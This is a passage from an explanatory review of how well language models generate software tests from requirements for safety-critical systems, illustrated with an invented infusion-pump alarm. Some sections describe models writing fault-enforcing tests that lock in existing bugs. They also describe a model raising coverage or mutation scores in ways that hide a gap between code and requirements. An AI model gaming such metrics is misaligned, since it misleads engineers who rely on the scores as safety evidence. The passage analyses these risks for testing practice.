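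Results varied a lot from bug to bug. All five models were perfect on a time-zone function, and all did badly on a rule that picks a number format by counting decimal digits. Ma and Eisty warn developers not to let generated oracles replace reviewed ones in safety-critical or calculation-heavy code. These models can probably write correct oracles for an alarm threshold, but they might not be able to for a dose calculation.

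The study's main weakness is that Ma and Eisty wrote the requirements after seeing the fixes. Each requirement therefore covers the behaviour that had gone wrong, while a real requirement is written before the bug and may not mention that behaviour. The study shows that models can often turn a relevant requirement into the right expected result, but not that a project's own requirements would have exposed these ten bugs.

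The percentages are also shares of test cases, not of bugs caught. Even the best model was wrong in about one case in nine, which would mean a lot of false alarms. The study used older models and covered only ten bugs from one library of text and number utilities, and Ma and Eisty themselves call it a pilot.

Expected results derived from a document are independent of the code, but they can still be wrong. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, had two small models write tests for programming-contest problems from the problem statement and up to three examples, without any program code. On inputs where three accepted solutions gave the same output, the models' expected results matched that output only 28% and 50% of the time.

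This is close to a worst case, because contest problems require long calculations and these models have only 7 and 9 billion parameters. Large recent models do far better. In the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, 94% to 96% of the tests written by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were valid, though those agents had unusually detailed specifications.

Konstantinou and colleagues repeated part of their July 2026 experiment with descriptions that other researchers had deliberately made vaguer. Tests based on these descriptions alone still caught 11 to 14 percentage points more of the faults than tests based on the descriptions and the faulty code together.

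This result may not carry over to user stories. The tasks were common beginner exercises, so a model can probably guess what a vague description leaves out. But it can't work out from general knowledge of pumps that "high" means 80 kPa in this project.

### Tests written once the bug is known

*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable result for models. It used 29 real bugs from open-source Python projects to compare generated tests with tests written by people. Tests by Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 20 of the bugs (69%), while the projects' existing tests detected five (17%), although both sets executed a similar share of the code.

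But the model's prompt included a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, while the developers had written their tests before the bug came to light or without it in mind. One of the generated tests has a comment explaining what the "buggy version" will return. Vathana and colleagues acknowledge this and say a fair comparison would give human testers the same information. They expect the model's advantage to disappear without that information.

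The 69% therefore measures how well a model can write a test for a fault that someone has already found and fixed. Such tests are useful because a team that repairs a fault in a pump needs to make sure it does not come back. Even with the patch, the model failed to provide one for nine of the 29 bugs. After a repair, the team can check that a new test is fault-revealing by running it on both the faulty and corrected versions of the program. Before anyone has found the fault, there is no corrected version to compare with, so a fault-enforcing test looks like any other passing test.

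## Do coverage and mutation scores show that generated tests are good?

A team can't count the faults it doesn't know about, so it usually measures how much of the code its tests execute (coverage) or how many small artificial changes to the code they detect (mutation score). Tools compute both scores without any information about what the software is supposed to do. DO-178C sets a coverage target, MC/DC, for the most critical aircraft software. Generated tests can meet that target in full and still miss the "more than 80" fault in the pump.

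### Four tests for one alarm decision

The pump should alarm when this expression is true:

> running and (pressure high or air detected)

Programmers call the whole expression a decision and its three parts conditions. Three conditions allow eight combinations of true and false. MC/DC requires only enough tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, and four tests are enough here. Each test's name gives the values of the three conditions in order.

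| Test | Running | Pressure high | Air detected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Alarm |
| FTF | False | True | False | Silence |
| TFF | True | False | False | Silence |
| TFT | True | False | True | Alarm |

One pair of tests isolates each condition:

- **Running:** TTF and FTF differ only in whether the pump is running, and the outcome changes.
- **Pressure high:** TTF and TFF differ only in the pressure, and the outcome changes.
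- **Air detected:** TFT and TFF differ only in whether there is air in the line, and the outcome changes.

A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests of this kind. If each test is a point and a line joins the two tests in each pair, there are n lines. These lines can't form a loop, because each one changes a different condition, so following them would never lead back to the starting values. Drawing n lines without a loop takes at least n + 1 points. For ten conditions, the minimum is 11 tests, compared with 1,024 possible combinations.

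This strict version is called unique-cause MC/DC. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025) describes a looser version, masking MC/DC, which lets other conditions change too if they cannot influence the outcome. It requires at least 2√n tests, rounded up, for n conditions, so a decision with 16 conditions needs at least eight tests instead of 17.

### Full MC/DC with the fault still there

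Now suppose the code alarms only above 80 kPa, while the requirement has "80 kPa or more". A tester, or a model, picks 100 kPa as a high pressure and 50 kPa as a normal one:

| Test | Inputs | Required outcome | Outcome of the faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | Running, 100 kPa, no air | Alarm | Alarm |
| FTF | Stopped, 100 kPa, no air | Silence | Silence |
| TFF | Running, 50 kPa, no air | Silence | Silence |
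| TFT | Running, 50 kPa, air | Alarm | Alarm |

All four tests pass and reach 100% MC/DC. The code and the requirement disagree only at exactly 80 kPa, and no test uses that value. MC/DC concerns how conditions combine, so "pressure high" counts as covered once the tests show that switching it between true and false changes the decision's outcome, wherever the threshold lies.

A forgotten condition is even harder to find this way. If the programmer had left out air detection, the decision would be "running and pressure high", and three tests would reach full MC/DC. Coverage is the share of existing code that the tests exercise, so missing code cannot lower it. An untested null input, one of the common omissions that Shi and colleagues found, may not lower it either, because other inputs may execute the same lines.

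The expected results don't affect the score either. A test that raises the pressure to 100 kPa and never checks the alarm earns as much coverage as one that checks it. According to *Efficient Test Data Generation for MC/DC with OCL and Search* (2024), Chilenski and Miller defined MC/DC more strictly, requiring tests to show that each condition can "independently and correctly affect the outcome of the decision". A coverage tool can check that the effect is independent, but someone has to compare the outcome with the requirement to check that it is correct.

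### Why DO-178C starts from the requirements

Under DO-178C, a team writes tests from the requirements and then measures how much of the code those tests cover. If some code remains uncovered, the team has to find out why. If the tests missed part of a requirement, the team can simply add a test. Adding a test does not resolve the problem if the requirement is incomplete, the code serves no requirement, or the code is deliberately inactive in this version of the product.

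Suppose the pump's alarm code contains an extra condition, "not in service mode", that no requirement mentions. Tests written from the requirements never switch service mode on, so the coverage report shows that no test has demonstrated the condition's effect. An engineer investigates and finds an undocumented way to silence the alarm.

A model given the code and told to raise coverage would probably write a test that switches service mode on and expects silence. The test would pass, coverage would reach 100%, and nobody would have a reason to investigate. The coverage gap was useful because it exposed a difference between the code and the requirements, which a test based on the code hides. *EQ-Robin* (Lee and Nam, 2025), a paper on generating MC/DC tests, also lists overfitting to the coverage measure as a risk of writing tests to satisfy it.

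### Two warnings from before language models

Researchers doubted these scores well before language models wrote tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, made 31,000 test suites by drawing random subsets of the developers' tests for five large Java programs. They compared each suite's coverage with the share of small artificial code changes it detected.

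Across suites of all sizes, higher coverage usually went with better detection. But suites with more tests tend to cover more code and catch more changes, so Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites of equal size. For Joda Time, a date and time library, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. (A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and type of coverage. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but is a poor target.

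They also suggested that aviation's MC/DC rule may add cost without adding quality, but their evidence for this is much weaker. They measured a related criterion instead of MC/DC, and their suites rarely reached very high coverage. The suites were also random subsets of tests, which are very different from a suite written from requirements in which engineers have explained every coverage gap.

Mutation scores have a similar problem. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, found that test suites that detect more artificial changes also detect more real faults, regardless of coverage. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, pointed out that this result did not account for suite size. When they accounted for it in their own data on real faults in C and Java programs,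 the correlation became weak. Fewer than 1% of the artificial changes behaved like the real faults, which adds a lot of noise to the score.

Yet the suites with the highest mutation scores found significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size. Adding tests for the mutations that a suite fails to detect can therefore improve it considerably, even though the score is a poor measure of how many real faults the suite will find.

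### The same question for generated tests

In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated both investigations with tests written by models. They used 318 faulty methods from the Java bug collection Defects4J, along with their corrected versions. Eleven models from 2025 or earlier, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, each wrote one suite from the corrected method and another from the faulty one. The prompts contained the method and surrounding code, but no separate requirement. The models produced 101,123 tests in total. A bug counted as detected if at least one test in the suite was fault-revealing.

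These are the correlations with bug detection when the models worked from correct code:

| Score | Comparing models | Suites from all models mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.617 | 0.368 |
| Branch coverage | 0.861 | 0.385 |
| Modified condition coverage, a relative of MC/DC | 0.573 | 0.379 |
| Raw mutation score | 0.863 | 0.475 |
| Normalised mutation score | 0.493 | 0.511 |

The raw mutation score counts all the artificial changes in a method, while the normalised score counts only those in code that the tests executed.

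Models whose tests covered more branches or detected more changes also tended to find more bugs. Among test suites from the same model, however, the correlations were weak, typically below 0.2 for coverage. So the scores may help a team choose between two models, but they are little help in predicting whether a particular suite will catch a bug. A team deciding whether to accept the tests for its pump needs the second kind of prediction.

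The comparison between models also has only 13 data points, from 11 models, two of which Zhao and colleagues ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The standard 95% confidence interval around 0.861 is therefore roughly 0.59 to 0.96, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats two settings of the same model as independent.

The correlations also depend on how methods are weighted. Those in the table give each method equal weight. When Zhao and colleagues instead pooled all branches and all changes, so that large methods counted for more, the correlation fell to 0.542 for branch coverage and 0.622 for the raw mutation score.

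Suite size does not seem to explain the link. When every suite was cut to three, five or ten tests, the correlation for branch coverage was still 0.679, 0.855 and 0.858, respectively. Zhao and colleagues think older studies found a larger effect of suite size because they drew tests from a pool for a whole project, where each extra test adds something new. A model writes a suite for one method, and the number of tests largely depends on how much that method does.

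None of this shows that raising coverage would make a model find more bugs. A more capable model probably reaches more branches and also chooses better expected results. If so, pushing a weaker model to reach more branches would raise its coverage score more than it would improve its tests.

### When the code is already faulty

All of those correlations come from tests written for correct code, which are meant to catch later mistakes. When the models received the faulty method instead, coverage was only weakly related to bug detection, both within and between models.

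Zhao and colleagues give an example from StringUtils.equals, the faulty text comparison in Commons Lang. From the corrected code, a model wrote a test asserting that "abc" stored as a String equals "abc" stored as a StringBuilder. From the faulty code, the same model asserted that the two differ, which makes the test fault-enforcing. Both tests execute the same lines of the faulty code, so no coverage measure could distinguish them.

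Mutation analysis does not apply here because it needs a suite that passes on the unchanged code. A test that exposes the existing fault already fails on that code, so the team has to remove it before the analysis.

For the pump, a correct test at exactly 80 kPa expects an alarm. The faulty code doesn't raise one, so the test fails and the mutation analysis excludes it. The mutation tool then changes "more than 80" to "80 or more", which corrects the fault. The tests at 50 and 100 kPa still pass, so the tool reports that the change survived. To detect the change, a model can add a test at 80 kPa that expects no alarm. This raises the mutation score, but the suite will now fail if someone corrects the code.

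A mutation score is useful again once someone has checked the expected results against the requirement and corrected the code. For the corrected pump, the expected result of the missing test at 80 kPa would be an alarm.

Most published scores for generated tests come from evaluations that do not consider faulty input code. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 16 earlier evaluations and found only one, by Huang and colleagues, that did. Nearly all 16 relied on coverage or on the share of tests that compile or pass, while five reported mutation scores and four measured whether the tests detected real bugs. A high score in an evaluation without faulty code is weak evidence of how the same model would handle a fault already in the code.

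### Models compared with exact methods for MC/DC

Teams have good reason to want help with MC/DC. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst and Veerhusen, 2001) reported a survey of the aviation software industry in which many developers considered the requirement difficult to meet and its cost exorbitant.

Korraprolu, Pinninti and Reddy (2025), in *Test Case Generation for Requirements in Natural Language*, measured how much MC/DC coverage tests achieve when language models write them from requirements alone. They wrote 25 requirements for embedded systems such as cars, aircraft and battery chargers, and built an executable model of each in Simulink, a tool for designing control systems as block diagrams. They gave each requirement to six language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and asked for "exhaustive test cases". They then ran the tests on the Simulink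 models to measure coverage.

*AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (Orimoloye and Reza, 2026), a survey, gives average coverage across the six models of 97.0% for execution, 78.9% for decisions, 77.8% for conditions and 43.9% for MC/DC. The tests ran almost everything but often failed to show that each condition could independently affect the decision. On simple requirements, the models did about as well as Simulink Design Verifier, a commercial tool that analyses the block diagram mathematically. On more complex ones, no model exceeded 25% MC/DC. Every model's tests scored 0% MC/DC on a check of an aircraft's wings, in which each condition depended on the results of others.

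Korraprolu and colleagues warn that the comparison between the language models and the commercial tool is not fair. The tool had the Simulink model, while the language models had only the text, and the prompt never asked for MC/DC. Current language models would very likely do better. The experiment also did not check whether the tests were correct, so even a high score would not have shown that the expected results were right. But it did use coverage as DO-178C intends, on tests written from requirements, and it found large gaps.

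In *Leveraging AI for MC/DC Unit Test Case Generation in Safety-Critical Systems*, a paper for medical-device engineers, Dorin (2026) asked models for MC/DC tests directly. The generated suites had deficiencies even for common logical expressions, and Dorin warns that people may accept them because the model's answers sound confident. He concludes that models can be used reliably for this work if a person supervises them and conventional analysis tools check the result. GCC, a free and widely used compiler, has measured masking MC/DC since 2024, so such a check can be inexpensive.

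For most decisions, though, a team doesn't need a language model to find the combinations. Lee and Nam (2025), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test Cases*, present a method called Robin's Rule that avoids listing all 2ⁿ combinations of n conditions. It rewrites the expression in a standard form, builds a table with n + 1 rows, and fills in true and false according to how "and" and "or" connect the conditions. It reached 100% unique-cause MC/DC with the minimum number of tests on each of 25 expressions, 15 of which were derived from the specification of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. VectorCAST, a commercial coverage tool, confirmed the results.

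Robin's Rule works only if each condition appears once in the decision. In "(A and B) or (A and C)", changing one A also changes the other. Such cases are rare in aircraft software. Lee and Nam cite an analysis of 20,256 decisions, of which only 70 repeated a condition. The pump's decision has no repeated conditions. Other exact methods translate the MC/DC rules into logical constraints and pass them to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy all of them.

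On real equipment, some combinations may be impossible or unsafe to set up. If stopping the pump always released the pressure, a tester could not run FTF, and the other three tests could not show the effect of "running". The tester could replace FTF with FFT, a stopped pump with air in the line, and pair that with TFT. EQ-Robin automates this kind of repair by rearranging the expression until Robin's Rule yields a set of tests that can all run. Lee and Nam demonstrate it on one expression from the collision-avoidance system.

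These algorithms solve the coverage problem exactly, but they start from an expression. If that expression comes from code with no check for air, they will produce three tests that achieve full coverage without testing for air. They also don't determine which pressure value to use for "high" or what the pump should do. A language model that reads the requirement could help with both questions, and an agent could run one of these algorithms to generate the combinations.

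### What each score can support

| Score | What it can support | What a team still has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests that compile and pass | The model wastes little effort on unusable tests | Whether the expected results are right |
| Statement or branch coverage | Finding code that no test executes, and a rough comparison of models on correct code | Whether the tests check what that code does |
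| MC/DC of requirements-based tests | Each condition in the code has changed an outcome during testing | Whether thresholds are right and no condition is missing |
| MC/DC of tests written from the code | The tests exercise the logic of the code as written | Whether that logic meets the requirements |
| Mutation score on code believed correct | The tests would notice many small changes made later | Whether the code is correct today |

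A team has to measure directly whether a model exposes existing faults, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. It can put the "more than 80" fault into a correct copy of the pump program, give the model only the faulty copy and the requirement, and run the generated tests on both versions. A useful suite has at least one fault-revealing test.

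## How good are tests generated from requirements in safety-critical industries?

The main industrial studies of tests generated from requirements asked engineers to rate the tests, compared them with existing ones, or looked for details that no requirement supports. Their results suggest that models write useful drafts that need a lot of checking. The studies didn't seed faults to see whether the tests would catch them, so they don't show how many hazardous faults the tests would find.

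### From a requirement to an executable test

The simplest approach is to give a model one requirement and ask for a test. Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering, did this for a lane-keeping assistant required, among other things, to "gently steer the vehicle back into the lane". The researchers checked whether each test had all the parts that standards such as ISO 26262 call for, but published no error rate. A test could pass this check and still use the wrong steering force for "gently".

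Larger systems follow the steps of a human test developer. Milchevski, Frank and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Generation of Test Specifications using Large Language Models for System-Level Requirements*, describe an assistant at Bosch, which makes car parts, built on the model Llama-3.1-70B:

1. A developer selects requirements that belong together.
2. The assistant searches earlier projects for similar requirements, and the developer picks some of their tests as examples. In trials, the search put a suitable requirement first 54% of the time and among the first ten 91% of the time.
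3. The model drafts a test design, such as a table of conditions and outcomes, and turns each row into a test specification with starting conditions, steps and expected values.
4. Other software can then turn the specification into code.

In a safety-critical project, someone also has to link each test to its requirement and review it. Errors can enter at every step, and the output often looks quite normal. These examples are from the invented pump project:

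| Step | What goes wrong | How the output looks |
|---|---|---|
| Select requirements | The developer leaves out a rule that lets nurses silence the alarm for two minutes | A tidy set of alarm tests, none of which uses the silence button |
| Supply context | The search returns a test for an older pump with a 100 kPa limit | A precise test that expects silence at 90 kPa |
| Draft the specification | The model picks 50 and 100 kPa as typical values | Clear steps and correct expected results, but no test at 80 kPa |
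| Write the code | The script enters a simulated pressure but never makes the pump use it | A test that expects silence passes because the pressure never rose |
| Link to the requirement | A pressure test gets the number of the sensor-failure requirement | The trace table lists sensor failure as tested |
| Review | The reviewer checks the wording but not the numbers | A signature under any of these errors |

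Bosch's published example shows how easy it is to miss such errors. A lane assist function may operate only if the car is going faster than 60 km/h, the driver has switched it on, and it detects clear lane markings. Milchevski and colleagues list four test purposes. In one, all three conditions hold. In each of the others, exactly one condition fails and the function should stay off. A program that didn't check for lane markings would fail one of these tests.

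The decision table that should lead to these purposes does not match them. In each of its three "off" rows, two conditions fail at once, so a program with no check for lane markings would still stay off in all three and pass every test based on the table. These tests would also not catch a missing check of the speed or the driver's switch. The example is synthetic, and people had reviewed it by hand.

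The finished specification also checks the function only at 65 and 55 km/h, never at exactly 60, so a program that switched on at 60 would pass. Its expected results include a status called "Ready", which doesn't appear in any of the three requirements. The status may come from another document, which a reviewer would have to find.

### Details that no requirement supports

A model that lacks a detail may make up a plausible one. *Cluster-Aware Dual-Level Test Specification Generation for Large-Scale Automotive Software Requirements* (Ayman, Sedik and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened in tests for seven sets of car software requirements. An automatic detector flagged any test with a number, component, operating condition or safety-critical action that it could not match to the requirements. When the model, which the paper does not name, was given one requirement at a time,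 the detector flagged 10.5% to 51.5% of the tests, depending on the set. When the model was also given related requirements and a summary of them, the range was 9.9% to 16.0%.

The detector can flag correct tests and miss incorrect ones. For example, it would probably accept a pump test that expects an alarm only above 80 kPa, because that number comes from the requirement.

Summaries can also lose details. Three engineers rated how well the summaries preserved quantities such as thresholds. They gave 4.34 out of 5 when the model summarised small batches and merged the results, but 3.38 when it summarised everything at once.

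Invented details can be welcome in ordinary software. *Acceptance Test Generation with Large Language Models* (Ferreira, Viegas and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool at Critical TechWorks, a software company in the car sector, that uses GPT-4 Turbo to write acceptance scenarios from user stories. One story let people switch data collection on or off in an app. The model added scenarios in which the server fails, the switch stays where it was and an error message appears, none of which the story mentioned. The tool's user replied that the team had not considered this case and had since created an error screen.

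How an infusion pump responds to a failure is a safety decision. If a team builds the pump to show an error and keep running because a model generated that behavior, the model's text has in effect become a safety requirement that nobody checked against the hazard analysis.

Models also lack information about where a system will run. In *System Test Case Design from Requirements Specifications* (2024), 87.7% of the tests that ChatGPT wrote from five specifications were valid, but 9.7% did not apply. Some of those checked security that was unnecessary on a closed company network.

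User stories leave the most detail unspecified. In *Behaviour Driven Development Scenario Generation with Large Language Models*, Rathnayake, Shahin and Abaei (2026) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini on 500 user stories from four business products. The models wrote poor scenarios from the stories alone but good ones from detailed requirement descriptions, even without the stories.

### Tests from regulations

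Regulations are longer and more detailed than user stories, but models still do badly at turning them directly into tests. In *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements*, Xue, Chen and Zhang (2026) asked GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 to do this for six sets of stock exchange rules, and compared the results with tests that financial firms use. Only 16.4% of the models' tests matched one of the firms' tests, and the models' tests covered only 38.1% of the firms' tests. For three senior test engineers, the figures were 92.4% and 95.6%.

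Xue and colleagues' own method, RAFT, reached 90.6% and 93.2% with the same models. Three models first list the concepts in the rules, and RAFT keeps those that at least two propose. The models also define a strict if-then format and a set of conditions that make a rule testable. One model then rewrites each rule in that format, and a conventional program rejects statements that break the format's grammar. An existing tool then generates the tests, including some at boundary values, so they should cover a pressure of exactly 80 kPa.

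A rule containing a vague word such as "high" should fail the testability check. But before RAFT passes the rule to an expert, a model tries to make it concrete and could add an invented threshold.

RAFT also scored well on material that Xue and colleagues call automotive, with an average F1 (a single score combining the two percentages above) of 92.7%. This material consists of two countries' traffic laws and a New Jersey driver manual, so the result is weak evidence of how RAFT would perform on software that controls a car. For two standards on connecting power plants to the grid, Xue and colleagues report an F1 of 94.3% in their results but 87.2% in their introduction. They still recommend expert review, especially for safety-critical tests.

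### When the specification becomes code

Carmakers often test software on a bench that links control hardware to a simulated vehicle. *Can Generative AI Produce Test Cases?* (Wynn-Williams, Tyrrell and colleagues, 2025) used data from an industrial partner to study how well models write scripts for such a bench. The paper has co-authors at FCA US, part of Stellantis.

In one test description, the engineer has to set whether the car key is present. To do this on the bench, a script must switch on an override before writing the new value. The same description also uses the signal name "StartCommand", but the signal is named "StartCmd" on the bench.

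A wrong name would probably stop the script, and someone would notice. If the script omitted the override, it would run with the key in whatever state it was already in, and could pass without testing anything.

The models, which could run on a secure company network, wrote correct instructions for 49.5% to 64.5% of 200 test steps, depending on the set-up. A complete system would probably do worse, because it would also have to search for the right signals and routines. The researchers did not test that search, and they found that irrelevant or inaccurate context made the results significantly worse.

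The figures are also for single steps. If errors were independent, a three-step test would have every step correct only 12% to 27% of the time. Errors probably cluster in the harder tests, which would make the real share somewhat higher. The incorrect instructions were very similar to the engineers' own, so they may be quick to fix but easy to overlook.

At Critical TechWorks, GPT-4 Turbo turned 50 acceptance scenarios into test scripts. All 50 had valid syntax, but only 30 accurately reflected their scenario. Twelve needed more context, four needed a small fix, and four were not worth repairing. Ferreira and colleagues call all but the last four helpful (92%). The scripts tested an online shop, and the researchers had chosen stories of medium to high quality.

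Most of these failures came from missing context. This is consistent with a survey finding in *Automatic High-Level Test Case Generation using Large Language Models* (2025) that practitioners' main difficulty was aligning tests with business requirements, not writing test scripts.

### Tests linked to the wrong requirement

Ayman and colleagues built a system that generates at least one test for every requirement, so its trace table has no gaps. To check whether each test matched its linked requirement, they compared the meaning of the test's text with that of every requirement in the set. Even when the prompt included related requirements, 14.6% to 28.0% of the tests were clearly closer in meaning to a different requirement than to their own. In two of the seven sets, including the related requirements slightly increased this share.

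Some of these links are correct, since requirements for the same feature often use similar words. The comparison can also miss bad tests, because "silence at 80 kPa" is worded much like "alarm at 80 kPa". But a reviewer who only checks that every requirement has a test will find none of these mismatches.

### Interactions, timing and hardware

Some faults appear only when two requirements apply at once. One of Ayman and colleagues' requirement sets, for an automated parking system, has one requirement that calls for stronger warnings as the car gets closer to an object and another that puts avoiding a collision ahead of finishing the manoeuvre. The model wrote a test in which the car has to both give the right warning and stop the manoeuvre. Another generated test checks that the display responds within 200 milliseconds in every language the driver can select.

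The system groups requirements by similarity of meaning and writes combined tests only for requirements in the same group. These tests involved 20% to 85% of the requirements, depending on the set. If the pump project's rules about low battery and alarm volume were put in different groups, no combined test would check whether the alarm is still loud enough on a weak battery.

Models show a related weakness on business software. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Test Analysis and Test Design*, they did well at finding single aspects to test but worse at combining them and at writing concrete test cases.

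Having a model chart the logic before it writes tests may help with conditions that are spread over several sentences. In *LLMCFG-TGen* (2025), a model turns a use case, a step-by-step description of how someone uses a system, into a kind of flow chart and then writes tests for the paths through it. But the tests will miss any branch that the model leaves out of the chart.

Timing is a problem because requirements often leave it out. With no time limit in the pump requirement, a generated test could check immediately and fail a good pump, or wait a minute and pass a dangerously slow one.

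Tests must also allow for how quickly hardware can change or respond. The lane assist test raises the speed over ten seconds because a real car can't jump from standstill to 65 km/h. An example script in Wynn-Williams and colleagues' study waits 100 milliseconds after each change to the cruise control speed. A model can copy these delays from earlier tests, but it cannot tell from a requirement how quickly a particular pump's pressure sensor reacts.

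### Ratings, similarity and passing runs

Liang and colleagues ask what evidence justifies using a generated test to judge software. Expert ratings are one possible form of evidence. Ten experienced test developers at Bosch used the assistant 87 times and rated its test designs 3.0 out of 5 and its specifications 3.2. At Critical TechWorks, users described the generated scenarios as useful in 95% of their replies, but they gave only 65 replies for 166 uses. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that people with good experiences may have been more likely to reply.

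Similarity to existing tests is easier to measure but can be very misleading. In an industry study from Japan, *Generating High-Level Test Cases from Requirements using LLM*, Masuda, Kouzawa and colleagues (2025) had a small version of GPT-4o write tests from public documents for Bluetooth and the Firefox browser. They counted two tests as a match if their texts were similar enough in meaning.

By this measure, the model covered 37% of the existing Firefox tests. But one existing test checks that the browser records the correct link after a redirect, while its match only checks that a database table can store a new entry. A browser could easily pass the second test and fail the first. For Bluetooth, the figure was 84% (81% in the abstract), but the published examples of matches are identification codes such as "AVRCP/CT/CON/BV-01-C", which don't show a test's steps or expected result.

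Which model is best can depend on whether scenarios are judged by expert ratings or by similarity to existing ones. In Rathnayake and colleagues' study, GPT-4's scenarios were the most similar, but human experts preferred Claude 3's.

For each measure, it is easy to think of a pump test that would score well and still miss the "more than 80" fault:

| Measure | Used by | A test that could score well |
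|---|---|---|
| All required parts are present | Fraunhofer IESE | A complete test that expects silence at 80 kPa |
| Expert rating | Milchevski and colleagues, Ferreira and colleagues | Clear, realistic tests at 50 and 100 kPa |
| Similarity to existing tests | Masuda and colleagues | A copy of a good test with "alarm" changed to "silence" |
| Details match the requirements | Ayman and colleagues | A test that expects an alarm only above 80 kPa |
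| Code matches the engineers' version | Wynn-Williams and colleagues | A faithful translation of a test that never reaches 80 kPa |

A generated test that runs and passes may still miss faults. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared how often tests pass with how often they detect faults in eight open-source projects, including online shops and a petition service. Agents received one requirement at a time, written as a scenario, and wrote code to test it without seeing the code that implements it. Qi and colleagues then ran 2,051 tests per agent on the complete program and on versions with small artificial changes.

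The agent with the highest pass rate, Codex with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, wrote passing tests for 82.8% of the requirements. For only 33.8% of the requirements, its test also detected every change that the developers' own test detected. The share rises to 53.9% if a test has to detect at least 95% of those changes. GPT-6 Sol, a more expensive model, did slightly worse than DeepSeek on both passing and detection.

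Of the tests that passed but missed changes, 90% to 99% did so where the requirement was unclear about the set-up or did not state the expected result. Safety-critical requirements are usually more explicit, so a team building a pump might see a smaller gap. But the artificial changes do not come from a hazard list, and the developers' tests may also miss dangerous faults. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that a suite catches the faults that could hurt a patient.

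### Time saved once review is included

Xue and colleagues found that experts needed about 5.7 hours to write the tests for each set of rules by hand, while RAFT took 2.5 hours in total, including about one hour of expert review. When models wrote tests directly from the rules, review alone took two to four hours because so many tests were wrong.

The Bosch developers estimated that the assistant saved them 30% to 40% of the time they usually spend on test specifications. They could review and edit the drafts as they worked, so the estimate probably accounts for some of the time spent checking them, but the time saved was not measured.

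Masuda and colleagues compare 20 minutes to generate about 100 tests with 500 minutes to write them by hand, assuming that writing each test takes five minutes. They do not count the time needed to review the generated tests. By their figures, there would be no time saving if review took 4.8 minutes per test.

For Firefox the margin is much smaller. The model generated an average of 117 tests per feature, while the existing suites had 19. At the same rate, writing 19 tests by hand would take 95 minutes, while generating the 117 took about 13. Reviewing the generated tests would cancel out the time saved if each took roughly 42 seconds. Masuda and colleagues are not very concerned about surplus tests because they expect to run them automatically, but in a certified project someone has to check each test before it counts as evidence.

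*Use of LLM for Testcase Automation in Automotive Industry* (Bagari, Prajapati and colleagues, 2025) reports about 67% less effort, but its abstract gives no separate figure for review.

### Little evidence outside the car industry

Most of the industrial evidence comes from carmakers and their suppliers, but the Critical TechWorks scripts tested a web shop rather than vehicle software. Orimoloye and Reza report that most industrial studies do not release their requirements or tests, so other researchers cannot check the results.

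In one cited study of satellite requirements, GPT-4 scored 90% and Mistral-7B scored 20% on the same documents. Because the gap is so large, one model's results are a poor guide to another's.

Published studies of language models on this task are very hard to find for avionics and rail, which both have a longer tradition of mathematical methods. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) generated tests from functional requirements without a language model and applied the method to industrial cases. Korraprolu and colleagues used language models on aircraft functions, but wrote the requirements themselves. In rail, *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) presents an industrial method for checking data for the European train control system, but offers only a "blueprint" for adding language models.

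*A Systematic Approach for Assessing Large Language Models' Test Case Generation Capability* (2025) mentions one study that used models to generate tests for the controllers that run industrial machines and plants. None of these studies covers medical devices or nuclear plants, so the most relevant results for an infusion pump team are those from cars and finance, though they apply only loosely.

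## Do models and experts agree on the quality of a user story?

Rathnayake and colleagues found that models tend to write poor test scenarios from bare user stories. A team could therefore have a model rate its stories, then improve the weak ones before anyone writes a test.

In published studies, models agree with experts moderately to very well, depending on the criterion and how researchers measure agreement. Few studies report how many bad stories a model approved, which a pump team most needs to know.

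### INVEST and the nurse's story

Bill Wake devised INVEST in 2003 for teams that practise Extreme Programming, an early agile method. Each letter stands for a quality of a good story. The invented pump story reads "As a nurse, I want the infusion pump to alarm when line pressure is high, so that I can clear a blockage", and it does well on most of them:

| Criterion | What it asks | The pump story |
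|---|---|---|
| Independent | Can the team build it in any order? | Partly, since the pump must be able to measure line pressure first |
| Negotiable | Does it leave the details for customer and programmer to work out? | Yes, "high" leaves the threshold open |
| Valuable | Does the customer care about it? | Yes, a nurse needs to know about a blockage |
| Estimable | Can the team judge the effort well enough to plan? | Probably, if the pump already has an alarm |
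| Small | Is it at most a few person-weeks of work? | Probably |
| Testable | Does the customer understand it well enough to write a test? | No, "high" has no threshold |

The word "high" makes the story more negotiable but less testable. Wake sees no conflict between the two criteria, because he treats the written story as the start of a conversation that ends in agreed tests. In the pump project, however, the threshold has to come from the hazard analysis, so the nurse and the programmer can't settle it between them. If a model rated the story well for being negotiable, the rating would be correct under INVEST but of little help with safety.

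### What a rule can check

The Quality User Story framework (QUS) splits quality more finely, into 13 criteria. A simple program can check the ones about form:

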